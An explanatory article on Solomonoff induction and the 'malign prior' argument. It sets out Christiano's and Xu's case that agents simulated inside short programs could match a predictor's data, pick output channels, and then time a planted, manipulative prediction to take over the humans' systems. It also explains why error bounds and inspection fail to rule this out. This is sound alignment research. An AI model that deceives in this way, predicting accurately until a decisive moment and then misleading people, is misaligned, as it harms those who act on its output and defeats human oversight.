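# Solomonoff induction and the difficulty of building a benign inductive prior

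## How Solomonoff induction predicts, and what it would mean for it to be benign

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting how a sequence will continue from the part already seen. Ray Solomonoff published it in 1964. The method takes every computer program that could have produced the data so far, gives each one a weight that halves with every extra bit of its length, and averages their predictions using those weights. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) explains that this combines Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the observations with William of Occam's preference for the simplest one.

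Philosophers have mostly argued about whether this solves the problem of induction. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, worried instead about whether anyone could safely rely on such a predictor for an important decision. Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that some short programs simulate whole worlds with agents in them, and that those agents might have reason to tamper with the predictions. Jessica Taylor's short post *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* then went through a series of repairs and found problems with each.

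### The sum over programs

The method works on strings of zeros and ones, but it still applies to a wide range of problems. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that any inductive problem, from forecasting tomorrow's weather to classifying objects, can be stated as predicting what comes next in a sequence.

The programs run on a universal machine, a computer that can imitate any other computer if given the right program. In the standard definition, this machine reads its program bit by bit from one tape and writes its output on another, where it can't change what it has already written. If the machine reads random coin flips instead of a chosen program, the flips will occasionally form a working program. The *universal prior* of a string x, written M(x), is the probability that the machine's output begins with x when its input is random coin flips.

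Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, gets from this picture to a formula by counting. Take all the bit strings of some large length L as candidate programs; there are 2^L of them. Suppose that a particular string of k bits is just enough to make the machine write x, so that no shorter beginning of it would do. Whatever bits come afterwards, the machine has already written x. There are 2^(L−k) ways to fill in those later bits, and together they make up a fraction 2^(−k) of all the candidates. Adding up these fractions gives

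M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p), over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

"Minimal" means that no shorter beginning of p would do, which keeps the sum from counting the same program again with padding on the end. A 10-bit program contributes 1/1,024 and an 11-bit program half of that. A string therefore gets a high prior if it has a short program, but also if it has a great many programs. Neth (2022) draws attention to this preference for strings with many programs, a second assumption, in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*.

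Prediction is then ordinary conditional probability. Having seen x, the probability that the next bit is 1 is

M(x1) / M(x),

where x1 means x followed by a 1. The denominator adds up every program that prints x, and the numerator only those that go on to print a 1. For a longer continuation y the ratio is M(xy) / M(x). There is one technical wrinkle. Some programs print x and then fall silent, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 can add up to slightly less than one. Rescaling them cures this, and the choice makes no difference to the arguments about malign hypotheses.

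### The same prior as a mixture of distributions

A sum over programs can handle chance even though each program does the same thing every time it runs. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) distinguishes programs in the sum that are deterministic in the ordinary sense from samplers, which read their code from the first part of the tape and then use the bits after it as random numbers.

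A sampler for a fair coin might need 5 bits of code. After 8 bits of data, the sum contains one version of this sampler whose random part matches those 8 bits. That version is 13 bits long, so it contributes 2^(−13). Treating "fair coin" as a single hypothesis gives the same number, since its prior weight of 2^(−5) is multiplied by the probability of 2^(−8) that it assigns to the data.

Doing this for all the programs at once turns the prior into a weighted average of probability distributions, known as the *mixture form*:

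M(x) ≈ the sum of w(h) × h(x), over all computable distributions h.

Here h(x) is the probability that hypothesis h assigns to the data x, and the weight w(h) is 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of the shortest description of h. (Strictly, the class is a little wider than the computable distributions. It also includes distributions that an algorithm can only approximate from below, and some that leave part of their probability unassigned.) Hutter states that the two forms are equal up to a constant factor. Leon Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* removes that factor by setting the weight of a distribution equal to the probability that random bits spell out any code for it, not just the shortest.

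*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) shows how the mixture learns. When a new bit arrives, each hypothesis's weight is multiplied by the probability it gave to that bit, and then all the weights are rescaled to add up to one. Before rescaling, a deterministic hypothesis keeps its full weight if it predicted the bit correctly and drops to zero if it didn't. The fair-coin hypothesis loses half its weight on every bit, whatever the bit is, which is the same reduction it would get from a program one bit longer.

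### Three hypotheses and one surprise

Suppose only three deterministic programs fit the data so far, with lengths of 10, 12 and 20 bits. (In reality there are infinitely many, but most are so long that they hardly matter here.) The 10-bit program predicts that the next bit is 1, and the other two predict 0.

| Program | Prior weight | Share while all three fit | Share after a 0 appears |
|---|---|---|---|
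| 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 79.9% | 0 |
| 12 bits | 1/4,096 | 20.0% | 99.6% |
| 20 bits | 1/1,048,576 | 0.08% | 0.4% |

The predictor gives a probability of about 80% to a 1. The next bit is a 0, which eliminates the 10-bit program for good and leaves the 12-bit program with almost all of the weight. The 20-bit program's share grows about fivefold, but only because the 10-bit program is gone. Its weight is still 1/256 of the 12-bit program's, as it was before any data came in.

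So evidence moves weight between hypotheses only where their predictions differ. If the three programs had all correctly predicted the next million bits, their shares would have stayed at 79.9%, 20.0% and 0.08%. If two programs match everything seen up to Tuesday and first differ on Wednesday, the odds between them on Tuesday are still their prior odds, which depend only on their lengths.

### Length on which machine?

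The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. The universal machine chosen to define the prior is the *reference machine*. The *description length* of a thing, known in the technical literature as its Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program for it on that machine. Neth shows that the choice of machine can strongly affect predictions. On a "natural" machine, an endless run of zeros has a shorter program than ten zeros followed by endless ones. On what he calls a "gruesome" machine, the second sequence has the shorter program, and a predictor built on that machine may well predict a one after ten zeros.

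The usual reply is that the damage is limited. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a fixed translation program, so changing machines changes description lengths by at most the length of the translator. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) points out that the change therefore adds at most a constant to the predictor's number of errors on a deterministic computable sequence.

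That is reassuring for someone who plans to watch an endless sequence and can tolerate a few more mistakes at the start, but much less so for someone who cares how two particular hypotheses compare at a particular time. Suppose a different machine shortened the 12-bit program in the example to 9 bits and left the others unchanged. That program would then start with about 67% of the weight instead of 20%. Three bits is a tiny change by the standards of this theory. Hutter, for instance, calls a constant of 100 "reasonable", and 100 bits of description length change the prior weight by a factor of about 10^30.

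### An ideal that nobody can run

No computer can calculate the universal prior. Calculating M(x) requires knowing which programs eventually print x, and for some programs that keep running without printing it, there is no way to tell whether they ever will. The best one can do is run all the programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and add 2^(−length) to a total whenever one of them prints x. The total rises towards M(x), but in general one can't tell how far below it the total still is. Predictions are even harder to approximate because each is a ratio of two such totals. Neth notes that a procedure for computing them will converge to the right value but need not get closer at every step.

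No computable predictor can learn every computable pattern, so cleverer programming would not help. The argument goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, and Sterkenburg gives a very short version of it. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by choosing, at each step, a bit to which the predictor assigns a probability of at most one half. This sequence is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor never does better on it than a coin toss.

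Solomonoff accepted this and still thought his prior could serve as "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems", a target for practical methods to approximate. Neth doubts that it can serve that purpose. All versions of the true universal prior agree in the long run, except on sequences to which they give probability zero, but two computable approximations to it can disagree forever, so the choice of approximation introduces its own bias.

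A real system would not automatically inherit the strengths or flaws of Solomonoff induction, but the ideal is still a sensible place to start. If a predictor with unlimited computing power and flawless Bayesian reasoning would give people a message that somebody had planted, it is hard to see how more computing power or more careful reasoning of the same kind would fix the problem.

### The person in the sealed room

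Taylor's post sets up a test case for this. People build a predictor on the universal prior, give it a long string of bits from a sensor, and ask it to predict the next bits. One could infer from the earlier data that these will come from a person who sits in a sealed room, thinks for a year, and reports a conclusion. The people outside read the predicted report and act on it without waiting for the real one, so they get the benefit of a year's thought in advance. When the year ends, the real report is added to the predictor's data. Taylor doubts that this is the best way to use such a predictor and offers it as a demonstration. The example is useful because it isolates one prediction that a great deal depends on and that nobody can check until after they have acted.

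The people outside presumably want the predictor to use a program that runs the laws of physics forward from some initial state, finds the sensor, and prints what the sensor registers. As Lang stresses, a hypothesis about someone's observations has to specify the observer's place and time as well as the universe. When this program reaches the sealed room, it simulates the person thinking for a year and prints the report. This program is the *intended hypothesis*, the one that produces the data for the reason people have in mind. If it holds nearly all the weight, the prediction is the report that the person would really give, or at least accurate probabilities for the reports that the person might give.

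Other programs print the same sensor data in other ways. One might simulate a quite different universe, in which intelligent life appears and spreads. Such a program also needs an *output channel*, a rule for reading a string of bits out of the world it simulates. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives the example of one cell in a grid world, sampled at a fixed frequency. If the inhabitants work out where the channel is, they can decide what it carries. They might send a perfect copy of our sensor's data up to the sealed room, and then send a report they wrote themselves. A *malign hypothesis* is a program containing agents who match the data until an important prediction and then distort that prediction for their own ends. Christiano and his critics dispute whether any such program is short enough to matter.

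A *benign prior* is one under which no malign hypothesis has enough weight to steer the predictions that people act on. How much is enough depends partly on how they use the predictor. In a toy version of the case, the intended hypothesis is 10 bits long and a malign one is 12. (Any real program that locates a sensor on Earth would be far longer.) If the people outside draw a report at random according to the predicted probabilities, they get the planted one about one time in five. If they always take the most probable report, they avoid the planted one, as long as the intended hypothesis is confident about what the person will say. If the two lengths are swapped, the planted report becomes the most probable, and always taking the most probable report fails every time. The number of malign programs also matters, because 1,024 different ones of 20 bits each, all sending the same message, weigh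 as much as one program of 10 bits. A prior could therefore fail to be benign even if every malign hypothesis in it looked negligible on its own.

Both hypotheses fit the sensor's entire record, so the record doesn't change the odds between them.

### Wrong by accident and wrong on purpose

The universal prior makes some peculiar mistakes even with no agents involved. Hutter works out what it predicts after a long unbroken run of ones, which might stand for days on which the sun rose. The probability of a zero on day n is roughly 2 to the power of minus the description length of n. This is generally small, but it jumps when n has a short description. The predictor therefore assigns a higher probability to a zero on day 2^20 (day 1,048,576) than on a nearby day without such a short description. The program "ones until day 2^20, then zeros" is short, so it keeps some weight until that day has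 passed.

That hypothesis is merely wrong. If the date it singles out fell in the middle of the report from the sealed room, that would be bad luck, and the people outside would probably see a string of zeros where they expected sentences and throw the prediction away. Neither the date nor the zeros depend on who is reading or what they are about to decide.

The agents in a malign hypothesis stop predicting accurately when the prediction matters most, and they choose their output for its effect on the reader. Taylor's post describes agents choosing bits that would let them take over the humans' system if the humans' predictor output them, such as a manipulative message. The message would read like a plausible report, since an implausible one would be useless to the agents. Inspecting the output catches the string of zeros, but it may not catch a message like this.

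Being benign is also different from being right. If the person in the sealed room goes astray in the seventh month and reports a foolish conclusion, a benign predictor will faithfully predict that conclusion, and the fault lies with whoever chose the thinker and acted on the report. A predictor controlled by a malign hypothesis may predict ten years of sensor data without error and then, for this one report, output something that the person in the room would not have written.

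## What the convergence guarantee promises and what it leaves open

Sterkenburg suggests calling a predictor universally reliable if it converges on every computable sequence, and the universal prior meets that standard. Its total error over an infinite sequence of data is also bounded, but the bound still allows for a deliberately misleading prediction.

### Where the ceiling comes from

The theorem measures error by *log loss*. If the predictor gave probability p to the bit that came next, its loss on that bit is −log2(p) bits. The loss is 0 when p is 1, 1 bit when p is 1/2, and about 20 bits when p is one in a million. Multiplying the probabilities the predictor gave to successive bits gives M(x), the probability it assigns to the whole string x, so its total loss on x is −log2 M(x).

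Suppose the data come from a computable distribution μ with description length K, so that μ has prior weight 2^(−K). In its mixture form, M(x) is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of them is 2^(−K) × μ(x). Therefore

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K) × μ(x), for every string x.

Hutter calls this property dominance. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

(−log2 M(x)) − (−log2 μ(x)) ≤ K.

The left side is the predictor's *excess* log loss, meaning how much more it has lost than a predictor that used μ from the start. That excess is at most K bits, however long x becomes.

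The excess on a single bit can be negative, if the predictor gave the outcome more probability than μ did. On average, such gains can't offset extra errors elsewhere, because no forecast has a lower expected log loss than the true probabilities. The expected excess at each step is therefore zero or more, and these expected excesses also add up to at most K.

The result can also be seen by tracking the intended hypothesis's share of the total weight. If that hypothesis is deterministic and always right, its share starts at 2^(−K) and grows by a factor of 1/p whenever the predictor as a whole gives the truth a probability of p. The share can't exceed 100%, which limits how often and how badly the predictor can go wrong.

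The theorem does not require later data to resemble earlier data, so it still applies if the sealed room is unlike anything the sensor has recorded. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) derives an error bound for Bayesian learning on neural networks that also holds for data outside the training distribution.

The theorem requires the truth to be computable. If a device read the predictor's output and always sent back the less likely bit, as in Putnam's argument, the predictor would incur at least one bit of log loss at every step. The theorem still holds only because a world containing a working universal predictor isn't computable, and so falls outside its scope. People who act on predictions create a milder version of this feedback loop, since their actions affect what the sensor records later. In Taylor's example, the report itself stays out of the loop as long as the person in the room never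 learns the prediction.

### Spending 100 bits

Suppose the intended hypothesis is deterministic and 100 bits long. The predictor may then lose up to 100 bits in total, and that loss could be distributed across its predictions in very different ways.

| Probability given to the truth | Cost of each such prediction | How many 100 bits allow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 bit | 100 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 bits | 30 |
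| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 bits | 10 |
| 1 in a million | 19.9 bits | 5 |
| 1 in 10^30 | 99.7 bits | 1 |

Five disastrous errors in a billion predictions is an excellent record, but it is much less reassuring to someone who needs one particular prediction to be right.

A planted report may add only a little to the predictor's total loss. Suppose that when people ask for the report, malign hypotheses that predict a planted one hold 99.9% of the weight, and the intended hypothesis and those that agree with it hold the remaining 0.1%. The predictor then gives the real report a probability of one in a thousand, a log loss of about 10 bits whether the report runs to a page or a thousand pages. When the real report arrives, it eliminates the malign hypotheses that predicted the planted one. But other malign hypotheses may have agreed with the intended hypothesis this time, and they could still outweigh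 it on the next important question. In the worst case this happens ten times, and the intended hypothesis's share climbs from 2^(−100) to about 79%.

A hundred bits is also optimistic, because the real intended program would be far longer, and every extra bit increases the total error the guarantee allows.

Hutter has a version of the theorem for decisions, in which each decision carries a loss between 0 and 1. If a person who knew the true probabilities would lose nothing, then a person who relies on the predictor has an expected total loss of at most 2K × ln 2. For K = 100 that is just under 139. If the worst outcome of a decision, a loss of 1, is that hostile agents take over that person's systems, the bound allows 138 takeovers.

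According to Hutter, a different prior would not substantially lower the bound on total errors. Any other prior that a short program can compute improves the bound by at most a constant, and by a counting argument, a number of errors proportional to K is unavoidable for most distributions. A more trustworthy prior would therefore have to help in some way other than lowering the total number of errors.

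### No promise about the next prediction

The theorem bounds the sum of the errors over all time, but those errors can occur at any point. Hutter states that, for someone with a fixed number of observations, total bounds "give no guarantee on the next instance".

Guarantees about individual predictions exist in simpler settings. For independent draws from a fixed distribution, such as repeated flips of one coin, the upper bound on the expected error at the nth draw shrinks in proportion to 1/n. A person can therefore rely on the next forecast more after a million flips than after a hundred.

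For data from an arbitrary computable source, Hutter could derive only a much weaker guarantee. Write K(n) for the description length of the number n, and s for the length of the shortest program that prints the data so far. Then, up to constant factors, the probability that the predictor gives to a wrong bit at step n lies between

2^(−K(n)) and 2^(2s − K(n)).

The lower limit causes the nervousness about round-numbered days described earlier. The upper limit should reassure people, but it is below one only when K(n) is greater than 2s. If s is 100, n must take more than 200 bits to describe. Ignoring constants, every number up to about 2^185 has a shorter description, so the guarantee rules nothing out for roughly the first 5 × 10^55 observations. A sensor that had recorded a billion bits a second since the Big Bang would have about 4 × 10^26 bits.

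The predictor may well do far better than this upper limit, which is what Hutter could prove. The real chance of error at an ordinary step could be tiny, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that for any particular prediction.

### Agreeing with the truth until a chosen time

A hypothesis that exploits this gap is easy to write down. It is the intended program with an added instruction to stop at step t and print some specified text instead. Until step t, the data can't change the odds between the two programs.

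Those odds depend on how many bits the addition takes. If t is a round number like 2^20, naming it might take ten bits. An arbitrary step among the first billion takes about 30 bits, plus perhaps 10 more to mark where the number ends. With 10 bits for t, 5 for the instruction to switch and 50 for a very short message, the altered program has 2^(−65) of the intended program's weight. It keeps that share until step t, but the share is too small to do harm.

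This suggests a general defence, which *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* considers. The defence is that accurate programs should always dominate, because a program that predicts accurately for N bits and then misbehaves must be more complicated than one that keeps predicting accurately. The post answers that this holds only when someone has written the misbehaviour into the program. A program that simulates a world with agents in it need not specify t or the text. The agents work out both, and would pick a moment when the prediction matters to them. The program has the same length whether they deviate at step 1,000, step one billion or never.

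The malign program is separate from the intended program, not an extended version of it, and the error bound doesn't determine which of the two is shorter.

In the 2025 post *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Wyeth argues that data should still help somewhat. Wyeth treats all the possible interventions as one hypothesis, that some agents will interfere at an unknown moment, and says that the moments worth interfering with have short descriptions. Fewer than 2^k numbers have a description shorter than k bits, so such moments must become rarer over time. A predictor that has passed through many of them without interference should eventually conclude that nobody is going to interfere.

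Wyeth doesn't think this settles the matter, because description lengths grow so slowly that the worry could last for many years. A rough count supports this. Fewer than about a million steps have descriptions under 20 bits, which is at most one in a thousand of the first billion steps but still a great many. Also, a step without interference is evidence only against agents who would have interfered at that step. Agents waiting for a bigger decision would leave the same long record without interference.

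### Predictions that nobody gets to check

In Taylor's example, the real report eventually arrives, and a hypothesis that predicted a different one loses weight. Many useful predictions are never tested like this. Suppose the people ask what would happen under plan A and under plan B, then carry out whichever looks better. If they choose A, they never find out what would have happened under B. A hypothesis could predict the results of A perfectly and falsely predict a catastrophe under B without losing any weight. It could do this at every choice the people faced and use none of the 100 bits.

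In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter prove a result of this kind about AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that forecasts with a universal prior and takes whichever actions maximise its expected future reward. Rewards run from 0 to 1. For any computable policy, even "do nothing", they define an environment that matches the predictions of an ordinary universal mixture for as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after any departure from it.

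Leike and Hutter give this environment a prior share of 1/(1 + ε), for a small number ε, and leave the rest to the ordinary mixture. With ε = 0.01, the share is about 99%. While the agent obeys the policy, the environment and the ordinary mixture give the same probability to everything that happens, so the share stays at about 99% however much data comes in. Departing from the policy has an expected reward below 0.01, so the agent will follow it unless it expects to earn less than 0.01 by obeying. Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior*. It still counts as universal because every hypothesis in the class keeps some weight, and the change makes ordinary programs only about 7 bits longer.

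If an agent earns a reward for each bit it guesses correctly, a dogmatic prior can keep it following a policy that guesses only a third of the bits correctly, which is worse than guessing at random.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that exploration can alleviate the problem. One method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts for a while as if it were true. However, Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp, an exploring agent with a convergence guarantee, has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. In the example with two plans, exploring would mean sometimes carrying out B despite the forecast of catastrophe.

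The dogmatic prior is not a flaw in pure prediction. A predictor that only watches a sequence eventually sees every bit, and its errors are bounded under any universal prior. Even AIXI succeeds at guessing bits if it maximizes only its next reward. When the next bit arrives whatever the agent does, a bad choice of prior can raise the bound on errors but can't prevent convergence.

### When a constant matters

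The error bound depends on the reference machine. Leike and Hutter describe a machine on which no program is shorter than m bits. Solomonoff induction on that machine still converges, but it is no longer guaranteed to make fewer than m errors, and the machine's designer can set m as high as they like.

The usual reply, as in the last section, is that changing machines makes only a constant difference and that universal priors agree in the long run. The theorem Neth cites for this agreement applies to any event, not just the next bit, including a report still a year away.

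But agreement in the limit can come too late. If a c-bit program translates between two machines, then by the dominance argument one predictor's total log loss exceeds the other's by at most c bits. This bound, too, limits the total excess loss but not when it occurs.

The effect on the odds between two particular hypotheses can be larger than c suggests. Suppose translating in either direction takes 10 bits. Switching to the other machine could make the malign program 10 bits shorter and the intended program 10 bits longer, which changes the odds by a factor of 2^20, or about a million. Odds of a thousand to one in favour of the intended program could become a thousand to one against. The same theorems would hold for both machines, and no one could tell from data gathered before the report which was the safer choice.

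A reason to prefer one machine would help. Leike and Hutter discuss an attempt by Markus Müller, who looked at how easily universal machines simulate one another and searched for a stable probability distribution over them, but no such distribution exists. Requiring short translations to and from some trusted machine doesn't solve the problem either, because somebody still has to choose the trusted machine.

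*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* suggests that this arbitrariness could be used as a defence. People could let very precise historical data determine which machine they use. Agents in other universes would then have to simulate that history in detail to find out which version of the prior they were trying to influence, which might deter them. The post notes that this could fail if simulating a precise history is easy in some universes, or if agents in different universes find ways to coordinate.

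Computable approximations of Solomonoff induction can disagree forever. Neth's dilemma is therefore a choice between a predictor that guarantees eventual agreement but that nobody can run, and an approximation that people can run but that lacks the guarantee. The guarantee was already of little use to the people outside the sealed room, because they have to act on the report this year.

### Can an error bound rule out programs with goals?

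The comments under Wyeth's post include an argument over how much the theorem proves. One commenter, who found none of the attacks on the Solomonoff prior convincing, proposed considering a computable version with limits on program length and running time. This version has a similar guarantee, in that its total error exceeds that of any predictor within those limits by at most that predictor's description length.

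A critic objected that besides having low error, a predictor should generalise well, have no goals of its own, and avoid self-fulfilling predictions. The critic asked why anyone should expect these properties if the programs inside the predictor aren't even meant to describe reality. The defender replied that the error bounds provide the assurance.

The critic disagreed, saying such bounds were asymptotic or average-case. If the predictor first found a program that did its own induction using a better prior, it would keep using that program. If the program also had goals, it could wait indefinitely before making a false prediction that served them. The critic offered perhaps $400 for a post explaining how error bounds could exclude this.

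The defender answered that the bound covers the total expected error, summed over every data point. The defender also admitted that the bound assumes programs can only output predictions, whereas on a real computer a program might try to tamper with the hardware. The critic already knew of the bound, and argued that programs with goals could have an excellent record over all their predictions, stay well within the limit, and "time their deliberately-incorrect predictions carefully".

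The defender is right that the bound on total error is finite and applies from the first bit onwards. But the critic is right that a program can stay within this bound while making one false prediction in a billion, and that the bound doesn't depend on how much harm the false prediction does.

The bound still restricts such a program when people later learn the truth. A false prediction then reduces the program's weight, possibly to zero, so it can't deceive people indefinitely. People who always learned the real answer and could recover from every mistake might tolerate the errors until the bound ruled out any more. They wouldn't know how much more error the bound allowed, because nobody can compute the description length of the true hypothesis. And if the first planted report persuaded them to hand over control of their systems, the real report would arrive too late to help.

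## How agents inside a hypothesis could come to control a prediction

The bound on total error allows a program to predict well at first and then give deceptive predictions, but such a program matters only if it starts with a lot of weight. In his 2016 blog post *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, Christiano argued that such programs would. He thought that if people used the universal prior to make a meaningful decision, programs containing agents would probably make up the largest part of it, perhaps by far. He called the agents "consequentialists", meaning only that they have preferences and act on them.

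His argument has six premises:

1. Some very short programs simulate large universes with simple, regular laws.
2. In some of these universes, life appears and spreads until it controls much of what happens there.
3. The inhabitants work out their own physics, and which machines and programs could be running it.
4. They find output channels they can control.
5. Through those channels they send the strings that important predictors elsewhere are receiving, so their program keeps fitting the data.
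6. When a decisive prediction comes up, they send something else.

Christiano expected the simulated universe to take very little code. A Turing machine is an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a fixed table of rules. He guessed that one with only two to four internal states could probably run a physics rich enough for life. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few rules and can form very complicated patterns. Xu also expects evolution to occur in many universes because it is a simple regularity. Since the universal prior doesn't penalise running time, a program can run for as long as it takes life to appear, spread and finish working out the physics of its universe.

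### When a detour makes a program shorter

The shortest program for data from our world could work by simulating a different world. Xu illustrates how this can happen with an invented programming language, python^10, which is ordinary Python except that the programmer has to type every letter of code ten times in a row. A program with 1,000 letters of code therefore grows to 10,000. But Python's exec command runs any text in quotation marks as a program, and the tenfold rule doesn't apply inside quotation marks. A programmer can type the four letters of exec ten times each and put an ordinary Python program in the quotation marks, which adds only about 40 characters.

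For nearly every task, the shortest python^10 program is in effect a Python program. If python^10 had security protections that Python lacked, those protections would not constrain the shortest programs.

Xu then considers how to predict what a particular person will type next. A program could simulate the person and the room, or the whole Earth, or the whole universe from its beginning. Simulating the universe may take the least code, because its initial conditions are simpler than those of Earth or of a room. Another program might be shorter still. It would simulate a simpler universe whose inhabitants have some reason to simulate ours, and print what they report about the person's typing. Those inhabitants could change the report.

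### Locating one camera

The intended hypothesis needs code for finding the sensor as well as code for physics. Christiano's example is a camera that people build in 2020 and connect to an AI. Nothing in physics marks this camera as special, so the program needs a rule that picks out Earth from all the planets and the camera from everything on Earth. The rule also has to follow the camera as it moves through space and turn the state of its sensor into bits.

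In a later discussion, Christiano imagined that our physics was the Game of Life. The camera's data might be stored on a hard disk, as the magnetisation of tiny regions of a moving object made of vast numbers of cells. A rule for reading that data would have to describe patterns that mean something only because of how engineers designed the disk, so it would be much longer than a rule for reading one particular cell at regular intervals.

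Agents who know their own physics can take advantage of this difference by working out which reading rules are short and putting the data where one of those rules will read it. The people who built the camera, by contrast, weren't trying to make it easy to locate with a short program. Holding a single cell to a chosen series of values might take immense engineering, but work done inside the simulation doesn't lengthen the program.

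The sampling also has to start at the right time. Xu notes that a rule that samples a Game of Life cell from the first moment would produce a lot of output before any life existed to control it. But the intended hypothesis also needs a starting time, since it mustn't begin reading before somebody switches on the camera. Large numbers can have very short descriptions, so specifying a late start need not add much to a hypothesis's length. A rule could also start sampling after a short pattern that never occurs naturally, which the agents could produce when they were ready.

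### Guessing at a channel from the inside

The agents can't see what their program prints, so they can only calculate which ways of reading bits out of their universe are simplest and try to control the bits read in those ways. For instance, if their universe began with a single live cell, the program would need few extra instructions to read from that cell's position. Reading a cell directly also takes fewer instructions than reading it and reversing its value.

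In Xu's example, one program in the prior simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints a 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 otherwise. People could control that program's output by moving iron. This would hardly be worth doing, because the rule for what to print is long and the program therefore has very little weight, but the same reasoning would lead people to simpler rules that matter more.

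Christiano later retold the argument as a story about our distant descendants. They discover that a Turing machine with 22 states would produce exactly their physics, and they become suspicious because they would expect to find a universe like that inside somebody's universal prior. They spend a tiny fraction of their resources simulating other civilisations to learn how those civilisations define universal priors and which decisions they use them for. Then they try to send messages, though they never find out whether any of their methods work. They run high-energy experiments that might make the machine print a bit, build structures the size of stars, and make enormous numbers of cameras.

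Most of these attempts would fail, but the same universe appears in many programs that read it in different ways, and the agents succeed in any program whose reading rule they guessed correctly. Whether they control the prediction depends on how much weight those programs have compared with programs that happen to read the camera. Christiano thought the agents had a huge advantage because they were trying to be read. The main disadvantage he saw was that they live later in history, in a universe with many more interesting things for a program to read.

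### Choosing only the strings that matter

The agents also have to decide what to send. They can't match every possible string, and Xu points out that no prediction method beats the universal prior on every string. But they have no reason to try, because they gain nothing from predicting data in a universe without life, or data that nobody will use for a decision.

The agents therefore assume that their string is going to a predictor that uses this prior, for a decision that matters. This is the *anthropic update*. Suppose such strings make up only one quadrillionth (10^-15) of the total prior weight. Agents who ignore all other strings can make each important string a quadrillion times more probable. This saves them about 50 bits, since 2^50 is about a quadrillion.

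The update also covers the choice of reference machine. Agents whose universe has a short program on one machine and a long program on another will concentrate on people who use the first machine. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion would use a suitable machine, which saves 20 to 30 bits. If only one decision in a thousand is important, the update saves another 10 bits.

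The intended hypothesis has no such advantage. A camera that informs an important decision is no easier to locate than one that nobody looks at, because importance does not appear in the laws of physics.

An important string can be described briefly in English, for example as "the data that somebody is using to make an important decision with this prior". But a program that searched for strings fitting this description, without simulating any agents who might tamper with them, would have to define the prior, what counts as using it, and what counts as important. Christiano argued that defining the prior alone would take far more code than a simple universe with life in it, because even a simple program for interpreting other programs is much longer than the simplest universes written in the same language. A program that simulates such a universe doesn't need to contain any of these definitions,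 because the agents inside it can work them out for themselves.

### Why the data favour the agents on average

Christiano also argued that agents who make the anthropic update should expect their hypothesis to gain weight as data come in. The agents try to imitate a distribution of strings that Christiano calls q. A string is drawn from q by picking at random from all the important decisions that anyone anywhere makes using the universal prior, with more important decisions more likely to be picked, and taking the string fed to the predictor.

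For strings drawn from q, no distribution has a lower expected log loss than q itself. Suppose the agents' hypothesis starts with a weight of 2^(−c), where c counts the bits for their universe, the channel and their decision to interfere. Suppose also that they imitate q perfectly. After data x, their share of the total weight is

2^(−c) × q(x) / M(x).

The logarithm of this share starts at −c. Its average change, over strings drawn from q, is the average of log2 q(x) − log2 M(x), which is the expected amount by which the universal prior's log loss exceeds q's. This amount can't be negative. The agents' share also can't exceed 100%, so its logarithm rises by between 0 and c bits on average.

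This doesn't mean that they beat the intended hypothesis. Most other programs make bad predictions for a camera and soon lose their weight, but the intended hypothesis predicts its own camera better than q does. It puts everything on one string, while agents imitating q have to divide their weight among all the important strings. If the intended hypothesis is deterministic and K bits long, the odds of the agents' hypothesis to the intended one after data x are

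2^(−c) × q(x) to 2^(−K).

Suppose the agents divide their weight among the important strings in proportion to the weights of the intended hypotheses for those strings. The anthropic update then raises our string's probability from 2^(−K) to 2^(s−K), where s is the number of bits saved. The odds of the agents' hypothesis against the intended one become 2^(s−c) to 1, where c is the number of bits needed to specify the agents' universe, channel and decision to interfere. The agents' hypothesis outweighs the intended one if c is less than s.

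With some invented numbers, this looks as follows.

| | Cheaper agents | Costlier agents |
|---|---|---|
| Universe, channel and decision to interfere (c) | 40 bits | 60 bits |
| Picking our string from those that matter (K − s) | 250 − 50 = 200 bits | 250 − 50 = 200 bits |
| Total for the agents | 240 bits | 260 bits |
| Total for the intended hypothesis (K) | 250 bits | 250 bits |
| Odds, agents to intended | 1,024 to 1 | 1 to 1,024 |

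Before any data arrive, even the agents that take more bits to specify have far more weight than the intended hypothesis, because 60 bits is much less than 250. They lose most of this lead as the data reveal which of the important strings the predictor is receiving. By the time people ask for the report from the sealed room, the agents still lead in the first case but have fallen behind in the second.

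Agents could hold most of the weight without doing harm. Christiano thought that some would keep predicting accurately, while most would have an agenda and would at some point give up part of their weight to pursue it. In the first case above, the agents hold 99.9% of the weight. If agents with a tenth of that weight predict a planted report and the rest predict the real one, the real report still has a probability of about 90%. To make a planted report the most probable, agents holding most of the weight would have to deviate at the same moment and in much the same way.

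### Mikulik's weaker premise

Vlad Mikulik's *Clarifying Consequentialists in the Solomonoff Prior* (July 2018) is one of the variations on Christiano's argument indexed in *Malign Prior Arguments* on the discussion forum LessWrong. Its one premise is that, for some strings, a program that simulates a reasoner who decides to output the string is shorter than the program we would naturally think of as the string's source. If so, most of the prior probability of those strings comes from programs that simulate reasoners.

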